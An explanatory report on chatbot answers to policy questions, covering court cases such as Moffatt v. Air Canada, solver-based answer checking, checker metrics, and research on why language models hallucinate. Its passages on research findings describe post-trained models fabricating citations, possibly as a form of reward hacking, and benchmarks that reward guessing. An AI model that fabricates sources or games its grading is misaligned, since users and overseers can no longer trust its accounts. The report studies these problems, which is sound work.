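# Language-model answers on policy and factual questions, compared with formally checked answers

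## What a policy question is and what it means to check an answer formally

Companies and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions about their own rules, such as whether a customer can still get a refund, how much leave an employee has left, or who qualifies for a benefit. These are policy questions, which are questions whose right answer depends on a written set of rules. Many of the chatbots run on language models, which write fluently but sometimes get the rules wrong. One proposed remedy is formalization, which means translating ordinary text into logical statements that a program can process. Once someone has translated both the rules and the answer, a solver can check the answer against the rules. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and so whether one follows from the others.

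### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, settled a much-cited dispute over a wrong answer of this kind. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply, which the decision quotes from Moffatt's screenshot, was that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's bereavement page, whose policy did not allow applications after travel was complete. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused the refund, though one of its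 representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal did not rule on whether Air Canada's contract terms could have protected it, because the airline tried to rely on them but never filed the text. The airline also did not explain what kind of chatbot it was running, so the false reply may not have been a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement by a language model that is false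 or has no support in the source it should rest on.

German courts have since ruled similarly. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had credited its two managing doctors with specialist titles they do not hold. The court rejected the clinic's arguments that the chatbot worked autonomously and that customers know such answers can be wrong, but it allowed an appeal. On 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued an interim injunction against Google over an AI Overview, a generated summary in its search results, that had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) identifies two similar German rulings from 2025. In January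 2026, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against an app's developer. It held that a provider is liable only if it is at fault, and that the app's "promise" to pay ¥100,000 for a wrong answer did not bind the developer, as the lawyer Ivy Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The outcome may have differed partly because the developer ran a general-purpose app and was not answering questions about its own rules. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decided case in the United States as of June, though a California law of 2025 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) found no reported South African case on the question as of October.

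### Which questions a solver can check

The simplest policy questions are about details the policy document states outright, such as how many days a customer has to apply. A solver can check the answer, but this adds little because anyone can compare the number with the text.

Moffatt's question was harder because the answer depended on how a rule with conditions applied to one person's circumstances. Solvers suit questions like this because the conditions are explicit and finite in number, and a fluent answer can easily get one of them wrong.

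Other questions call for a calculation from several rules. The damages in the Moffatt decision are an example, and the tribunal made two arithmetic errors in calculating them. It took a bereavement fare of $380 for each flight, added fixed charges and tax, and subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the tribunal used $1,630.36. It then added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 and got $474.23 instead of $464.23. With these errors corrected, the tribunal's method gives an award of $670.88, twenty dollars more than Moffatt received. A solver that handles arithmetic would catch both errors if someone had entered the amounts and rules correctly.

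Procedures that unfold over time are harder to check and can need a different formal tool, even when their rules are clear. In *Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems*, Pham, Tran and Bui (2025) worked on questions about academic procedures, where a student moves from one status to another and each move has its own conditions. They argue that systems combining a language model with a standard solver remain limited to static logic and handle such sequences poorly. Their own system instead uses model checking, which tests whether a property holds across a map of possible states and the steps between them.

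Open factual questions have no governing document, so a solver is almost useless for them. Sixth Tone reported that when the Hangzhou user asked about a university, the app made up a campus and kept stating that it existed. Without agreed rules or facts to test that claim against, a solver could at most have detected contradictions in the app's answers. A list of the university's campuses would have turned the question into a lookup. Even where rules exist, *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), which covers small models run on local hardware, predicts a gain only for structured tasks with explicit constraints, where a single answer from the model is not trustworthy and the system can catch translation errors before they reach the final answer.

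### Rules, premises and conclusions

An invented leave policy of two lines is enough to introduce the logic:

> An employee with at least 12 months' service who gives at least 8 weeks' notice may take parental leave.
>
> An employee with less than 12 months' service may not take parental leave.

A *variable* is a named slot for a fact that differs from case to case. This policy needs three: *service*, a number of months; *notice*, a number of weeks; and *leave*, which is true if the employee may take parental leave and false otherwise. A *rule* is a statement that connects variables:

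- if service ≥ 12 and notice ≥ 8, then leave is true
- if service < 12, then leave is false

The variables and rules together form a policy model, the logical version of the policy document. To check an answer, the solver starts from the rules and any facts the employee has supplied. These are the *premises*, the statements it takes as given. The *conclusion* is the claim in the chatbot's answer. A conclusion *follows from* the premises if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. It is *consistent with* them if it and the premises are all true in at least one situation.

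To test whether an answer follows from the premises, the solver adds the opposite of the answer to them and searches for values that make everything true. If no such values exist, the answer follows. For example, suppose an employee has 14 months' service and has given 10 weeks' notice, and the answer is "yes, you may take leave". The opposite makes leave false, but the first rule makes leave true for anyone with those figures, so no values work and the answer follows. If the rules contradict each other, no values ever work and every answer "follows", so a checker should first test the premises for consistency. Running the search twice, once with the answer and once with its opposite, sorts answers as shown below.

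| Facts in the question | Chatbot's answer | Can the answer be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months, 10 weeks' notice | Yes | Yes | No | Follows |
| 7 months, 10 weeks' notice | Yes | No | Yes | Contradiction |
| 14 months, 10 weeks' notice | Yes, on full pay | Yes | Yes | Unsupported addition |
| 14 months, notice unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Omitted condition |

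A *contradiction* is an answer that cannot be true if the premises are true. Air Canada's chatbot produced one when it invited applications from people who had already travelled, which the written policy did not allow.

An *unsupported addition* is a claim that the premises neither establish nor exclude. The leave policy has no rule about pay, so "on full pay" might be true but has no support in the policy. The Hamm case seems to be an example, at least on the clinic's account. The clinic maintained that its chatbot could draw only on the clinic's own web pages and standard answers, which both sides agreed contained nothing false about the two doctors' qualifications. The chatbot still called the doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine, a specialist title that does not exist in Germany.

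An answer has an *omitted condition* when it leaves out something it depends on. If an employee has not mentioned notice, "yes" is too strong, but "yes, if you give 8 weeks' notice" follows from the rules. The solver's two searches give the same results for an omitted condition as for an unsupported addition, but fixing an omitted condition means adding a clause, while fixing an unsupported addition means deleting a claim.

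A solver also applies only what the policy model states, whereas people fill in gaps. Suppose an employee has 14 months' service and gives 3 weeks' notice. Most readers would assume that the policy refuses the leave, but neither line covers the case, so neither "yes" nor "no" follows. Whoever writes the policy model has to notice the gap and decide what the policy means. Similarly, on 17 November Moffatt had flown to Toronto but had not yet flown back, and the two flights were booked as separate tickets. The tribunal never discussed whether one leg of such a trip counts as completed travel, but the writer of a policy model would have to decide before the solver could run.

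An answer is formally checked when a person or a language model has translated it into logic and a solver has tested it against a policy model. *VERAFI* (2025) credits Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) with demonstrating in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that a language model can do the translation. It names an Amazon checking service as a commercial version.

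### How to score a checker

Any checker, whether a solver, a second language model or a clerk, approves some answers and defers on the rest. Deferral means declining to approve an answer, so that someone revises it, withholds it or passes it to a person. The mistake that matters most is the false approval, a wrong answer that the checker passes as right. Three measures describe how a checker performs:

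- The *soundness rate* is the share of all checked answers that are not false approvals.
- *Precision* is the share of approved answers that are right.
- *Recall* is the share of right answers that the checker approves.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 700 right and 300 wrong, and two checkers, A and B, check all of them. The table also includes two trivial checkers for comparison.

| Checker | Right answers approved | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
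|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 15% |
| B | 385 | 27 | 97.3% | 93.4% | 55% |
| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |
| Approves everything | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The soundness rate is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because it counts all the answers checked, including those the checker didn't approve. A scores 99.5% because it wrongly approved only 5 of 1,000 answers, but it approved only 110 in total, so one in 22 of its approvals is wrong. A checker that approves nothing gets a perfect score but is useless. The rate also rises when the chatbot improves, even if the checker stays the same. If 950 of 1,000 answers were right, a checker that approved everything would score 95%. A soundness rate therefore means little without the recall and, preferably, the share of the chatbot's answers that were right.

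The clinic in the Hamm case ended up with something like a low-recall checker. After the complaint, it instructed the chatbot to reply neutrally to questions about specialists and added a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist". This stops the false claims, but presumably also stops true ones about other doctors the clinic had advertised who did hold specialist titles.

B approves 280 more right answers than A but also 22 more wrong ones, so B is the better checker unless one false approval does more harm than about 13 needless deferrals. A false approval probably doesn't do that much harm when the question is about a hotel's breakfast hours, but it might when the question is whether someone will lose a benefit.

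People disagree about how to make answers to policy questions reliable. Some think better language models will be accurate enough if they receive the relevant document with each question and a second language model, called a model judge, reviews the answer. Supporters of solvers want a logical test of every answer, because a model judge is itself only probably right. *Position* (2026) makes this argument for tasks with strict constraints. Advocates of rules as code want people to write the rules as a program in advance, so that the program computes the answer and the language model handles only the conversation. Sceptics of formal methods reply that a solver checks only a formal translation, so errors move from the answer into the translation, where fewer people can spot them.

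## Why language models give fluent but wrong answers about rules

The best remedy depends partly on what causes the errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation that covers both stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit a model to a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In post-training, they turn the base model into a useful assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

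### Why training on text produces false statements

During pretraining, a model does well by giving high probability to text that people wrote. OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* points out that nobody labels this text true or false. The model therefore learns only from examples of fluent language, which are enough for spelling, because it follows patterns, but not for a little-known person's birthday, which could be any date. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

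The formal argument is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any base model can serve as a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories: accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. Now test this classifier on a mixture. Half the statements come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume is free of errors, and the other half are invalid statements picked at random. They prove that

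> err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the base model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates is invalid
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid")
- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, E is the set of plausible statements that are errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets
- δ is a calibration gap. Take every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, which is the classifier's threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives these statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

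To prove the bound, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction *k* of the invalid statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E| in the model, so together they make up at least a fraction *k* of the model's output. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction *m* of the training text. Then the model's total probability for statements below the threshold must be within δ of *m*. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least *k* + *m* − |V|/|E| − δ. The classifier's error rate is the average of *k* and *m*, which explains the factor of 2.

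Each question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of the mixture and δ is 1%, the base model must give a false answer at least 18% of the time.

A model can avoid the bound if δ is large. For example, a model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, but its output looks nothing like the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if δ were not zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities by the same factor would fit the training text better. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this, as the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training reduced both the model's hallucinations and its calibration.

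The inequality doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, which include many policy questions, because with only one wrong answer |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is zero or negative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with C options, where exactly one is right and "I don't know" is not among them. The error rate is then at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could reach. For yes-or-no questions that factor is 1. So if no model of a given type can tell right answers to yes-or-no refund questions from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy, every model of that type will answer at least 10% of those questions wrongly.

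### Facts that appear only once

The second bound covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the data could reveal. It depends on the *singleton rate*, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

> err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and δ is again the calibration gap. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that appeared only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays people ask about next will be missing from the sample. The model has no information about those birthdays, but a calibrated model still answers about as often as the training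 text does.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With δ at zero, the formula's correction terms lower this figure to 19% for a billion training examples and to about 8% for a million, where the third term alone subtracts almost 12 points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large collections.

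Some empirical evidence supports this. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied an earlier version of the bound because researchers can directly observe and change the singleton rate, unlike the classifier's error rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that more novelty in the training data led to more hallucination in Miao and Kearns's simulations, as the theory predicts. Error rates outside the laboratory also vary with how settled a topic is. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations, cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were false when the questions concerned science with a broad consensus, though it calls this evidence "episodic".

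### How grading rewards a guess

Vempala notes that post-training could in principle reduce these errors to zero, because a model can learn to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

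Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

> q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, and adding qt to both sides gives q > t.

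With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0. Setting *t* to 0 removes the penalty and gives the usual grading.

OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below show those results under different penalties.

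| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse their order. At *t* = 0.9, both models score lower than one that never answers, though this comparison is a little unfair because neither was told about a penalty.

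The same arithmetic applies to checkers. Checkers A and B break even at about 13 needless deferrals per false approval, which corresponds to a *t* of about 0.93. Kalai and colleagues think matching penalties to real harms is impractical for general benchmarks, because the harms depend on the application and the users. An organization that runs one chatbot for one purpose can probably do it more easily.

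### What this implies for an organization's own rules

Kalai and colleagues don't discuss company policies, so applying their account to company policies is an inference. A staff handbook usually sits behind a login and never enters the training data. In that case, a model that answers a question about the notice period without the handbook has to guess, as it would about a birthday that isn't in its training data.

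The comparison with birthdays is imperfect because the second bound assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, whereas policies resemble one another. A notice period is much more likely to be 4 weeks than 37 days, and the training data presumably include many published handbooks, so the model will tend to answer with typical terms. Its guesses are therefore right more often than random ones would be, especially for an employer with ordinary terms, but the wrong ones are hard to notice. If the invented leave policy above requires 8 weeks' notice and a chatbot answers "4 weeks", an employee has no reason to doubt it, because 4 weeks is a normal notice period.

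Even when a policy is public, a model may reproduce an outdated version. A shop's refund page, for example, may well be in the training data, perhaps in several versions from different years. More training on public text wouldn't reliably fix this, because the shop can change its rules after training ends.

Giving the model the current document along with the question should remove most of the guessing about terms, but the model still has to read and apply them.

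### Errors that remain when the model has the document

Researchers call an answer that contradicts the prompt an *intrinsic* hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The question contains everything needed to answer it, yet DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to V3 being a poor model for the task, since missing facts can't explain it.

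A wrong answer about a policy that is in the prompt is an error of the same type. At least six things can go wrong, counting the search for the right passage as one of them. Suppose a shop has this refund policy:

> *Returns*
>
> Rule 1. A customer may return an unused item for a refund within 21 days of delivery.
>
> Rule 2. A customer may return a faulty item for a refund within 12 months of delivery, used or unused.
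>
> *Sale items*
>
> Rule 3. Rule 1 does not cover items bought at a reduced price.
>
> *General*
>
> Rule 4. The shop gives no other refunds.

| What goes wrong | Customer's situation | Chatbot's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | Working, unused lamp, delivered 25 days ago; the search finds only the shop's delivery page | Yes, you have 30 days | No, the limit is 21 days |
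| Prior knowledge overrides the text | The same lamp, with the whole policy in the prompt | Yes, you have 30 days | No, the limit is 21 days |
| An exception is in another section | Working, unused lamp, bought at half price, delivered 5 days ago | Yes, you are within 21 days | No, because of rule 3 |
| The answer drops a condition | Working, full-price lamp, used once, delivered 5 days ago | Yes, you are within 21 days | No, because it is used |
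| The model doesn't compare alternatives | Kettle that broke 3 months after delivery | No, the 21 days have passed | Yes, under rule 2 |
| The customer left out a fact | "My lamp came last week. Can I return it?" | Yes | Yes if it is faulty, or if it is unused and was full price |

The problems in the first two rows lead to the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, someone has to look at what the search software passed to the model. The difference matters because better search can fix only the first problem.

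The evidence for these failures is uneven. On missed passages, Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites Magesh and colleagues, who put fabrication at 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools. Those tools search a case-law database before they answer, but Naboulsi notes that the search may miss the right case. The range doesn't separate failed searches from misread results, so it shows only that considerable error remains even with search. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds no clear answer, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

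One inference from the account above is that prior knowledge can override the text. If training has made "30 days" a very likely continuation of a sentence about refunds, a single "21" in the prompt has to outweigh that training. The risk should be highest for policies with one unusual term among many ordinary ones.

There is better evidence that models struggle with conditions and exceptions. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a generator that writes artificial policy documents, along with user requests and the right result for each. A model must apply the policy's rules to work out several values for each request, and the researchers can vary how deeply the if-else conditions are nested. When each task needed twelve values, the success rate of Qwen-3-32B fell from 71% with one level of conditions to 25% with two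 and 11% with three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 47% to 3% and then to zero. With only three values per task, the drop was much smaller, from 83% to 68% for Qwen.

Those figures understate the models' accuracy on single decisions. If a task succeeds only when all twelve values are right and errors are independent, Qwen's 71% and 11% correspond to about 97% and 83% accuracy per value. A typical refund question needs only one or two such decisions. The models in the test are also well behind today's best, so the decline with depth is more informative than the percentages. Still, a rise in the error rate per decision from about 3% to 17% is large for two extra levels of nesting. The experiment varied how deeply the conditions were nested, not how far apart they were in the document, so it is more relevant to dropped conditions than to exceptions in other sections.

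Liu and colleagues also report that an agent built on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse on some tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, even though the policy documents were as short as 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They write that real policy prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, also found that most errors are reasoning errors when a task comes with instructions. Of 3,499 errors on Natural, an instruction-following benchmark, they classified 88.9% as reasoning errors and the rest as factual mistakes. On a mathematics benchmark, 98.1% were reasoning errors. Neither benchmark consists of policy questions, but answering from a supplied policy is closer to following instructions than to recalling facts, so most errors there are probably reasoning errors too.

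Failure to compare alternatives seems to follow from the same weakness. To answer the kettle question correctly, a model has to determine that rule 1 doesn't settle it and go on to rule 2. Liu and colleagues' benchmark varied the depth of conditions but didn't isolate competing routes to the same result, so this row of the table is only an illustration.

When a question leaves out facts needed to answer it, the right response is to ask the customer for them or give a conditional answer. Some training seems to make models worse at this. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues across 20 datasets, in which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models invented the missing context in some of their extra reasoning. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so the exact figure may not mean much. Kalai and colleagues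 acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this kind of error, because under it, whether an answer is an error depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the user had in mind.

### Objections to the statistical account

The bounds apply to base models, but companies deploy assistants that have gone through post-training and often have access to search. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, so hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. The theorems therefore don't explain why deployed assistants still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues explain those mistakes with the argument about grading, which combines simple decision theory with an empirical claim about how developers train and select models.

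That empirical claim is harder to establish. OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations influence which models developers build and release, and some also serve as training data. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues that supports the idea that training on such evaluations can contribute. They trained models on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers but not declining to answer. The models became more likely to call unavailable software tools, even though the training had involved no tools. Ravikumar interprets this as a sign that the training taught them always to produce something.

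Naboulsi tested the incentive explanation more directly, using citations. After registering predictions in advance, Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the base models. These results are what the incentive explanation predicts, because a fake citation is as convincing as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

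But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and the results didn't show this. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the results just as well, since a model asked for sources will supply some. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward produces fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The low fabrication rate for base models also doesn't fit well with the idea that errors originate in pretraining, though the rate may be low simply because base models offer fewer citations.

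Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The definition would not work for a private leave policy, which determines the right answer but is absent from the training text. The 2025 version avoids this problem because it allows any division of plausible statements into valid ones and errors, so a valid answer can be defined as one that follows from the policy. The theory still assumes that the training text contains no errors, but its authors expect flawed text to increase the model's errors, so a lower bound on them would still hold.

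Others doubt that "I don't know" is much of a remedy. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that for some classes of problem, a system that never errs may have to severely restrict the range of questions it answers. The result is from computability theory, which studies what any program can do in principle, and it doesn't estimate how often real models would have to abstain. It probably has little bearing on refund rules, since a program can work through a finite list of explicit conditions. Even so, the more cautious model in the SimpleQA results above left over half the questions unanswered, and a customer-service chatbot that did the same would leave many people having to phone instead.

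For policy questions, the account's most important limitation may be that it is least specific about the errors that remain once the model has the document. The first inequality covers them in a sense, since a model that can't tell a right reading of the refund policy from a wrong one will produce wrong readings. But we can't use it to predict how often that happens, or whether a longer policy or a buried exception will make it worse. That takes experiments like the one by Liu and colleagues, and the results can change with each new model.

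## The case for better models, supplied documents and a second model as judge

Many AI developers treat wrong answers to policy questions as an engineering problem that ordinary tools can solve. They would give a good model the right document, let it decline when it is unsure, and have a second model judge the result. A clerk can answer a customer by reading the refund policy, without translating it into logic, and on this view a model that reads as well as the clerk can do the same. Supporters can add that solvers usually depend on a language model to translate the policy and the answer into logic, and a model that reads rules well enough to translate them may well be able to apply them.

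In their 2025 post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They don't expect accuracy to reach 100%, since some questions can't be answered, so in their view avoiding hallucinations depends on models detecting their own uncertainty. That can be easier than answering correctly. A small model that can't read any Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that can read a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

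There is some evidence that errors are falling. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. The comparison may slightly overstate Astra's improvement, because the users had flagged errors made by earlier models, possibly including Sol.

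The results for Anthropic's models are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer without documents or search. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on the same test's overall index but 15th on avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and earlier messages significantly less often than previous Claude models, a finding that is probably more relevant to policy questions.

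### Training models to decline

Developers do much of their post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and a program rewards the right answers. *KARL* (2026) cites studies in which the standard version of this training made models more confident and less likely to decline to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to reward right answers, give nothing for declining and subtract a fixed amount for wrong ones. The model then learns to answer only when its chance of being right is above a break-even point, as under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

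Training fixes the break-even point, however, so an organization with different stakes generally has to retrain the model or choose another one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it receives. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adapts the reward to models that search before they answer. For each question, it sets the reward for declining based on how often an earlier version of the model got that question right, and it adjusts that reward during training if the model starts to decline too often or too rarely.

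Such training can also reduce the number of right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for several models and datasets, that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls how much accuracy a model loses in exchange for fewer hallucinations. Suppose one setting avoids 10 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses 20 right ones. That is probably worthwhile for questions about benefits but not for questions about breakfast hours. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar control on competition mathematics, where wrong answers fell quickly as the researchers raised the confidence they required.

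A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) changes only the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of stating in the prompt how the answer will be scored. They asked four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. When they offered GPT-5 half a point for declining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, its net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) rose from 5 to 18. Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46.

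However, when declining earned more credit (0.75 and 0.9 points, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9), all four models scored below zero on the penalty scale, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

### Retrieval: finding and citing the right passage

A model that declines well still can't tell an employee the notice period if it has never seen the handbook. The usual solution is *retrieval-augmented generation*, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020: software searches the organization's documents and puts the relevant passages in the prompt. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a current version from FlowX.AI, the company they work for. With a citation step added, such a system works roughly like this:

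1. Software splits each document into passages, ideally where the topic changes.
2. It turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and stores the result.
3. When a question arrives, the software looks for passages with similar embeddings and also for passages that share the question's words. The word search helps with things like form numbers, which embeddings can blur.
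4. A slower model reads the question together with each candidate passage and moves the most relevant ones to the top.
5. The language model answers from those passages and cites the one behind each claim.

Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. For example, a customer might ask whether the shop's refund policy above lets them return an unused, half-price lamp that arrived 5 days ago. Rule 1, on returns within 21 days, matches the question well. Rule 3 excludes sale items, but it is under a different heading and contains neither "return" nor "refund", so the search may miss it.

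For harder questions, the FlowX.AI system breaks the question into parts, searches for each part, grades the results and searches again with new wording if none are relevant. A separate search for "reduced price" might then find rule 3. For a single short policy, supplying the whole document is simpler than searching it. Today's leading models can read even a 50,000-token policy at once, so retrieval matters most to organizations with hundreds of documents or several versions of the same one.

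Citations let customers and staff look up the rule, and a simple program can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the document. But an answer can cite a real rule and still be wrong. For example, "Yes, you are within 21 days (rule 1)" is the wrong answer for the customer with the half-price lamp, who can't have a refund.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A person or a program therefore has to compare the answer with the source. Early automatic checkers did this one claim at a time. RefChecker, which Amazon researchers published in 2024, uses a language model to break an answer into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then labels each statement as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. MiniCheck, by Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), is a small model that checks whether a document supports a given sentence. Its training examples were cheap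 to produce because they came from a larger language model.

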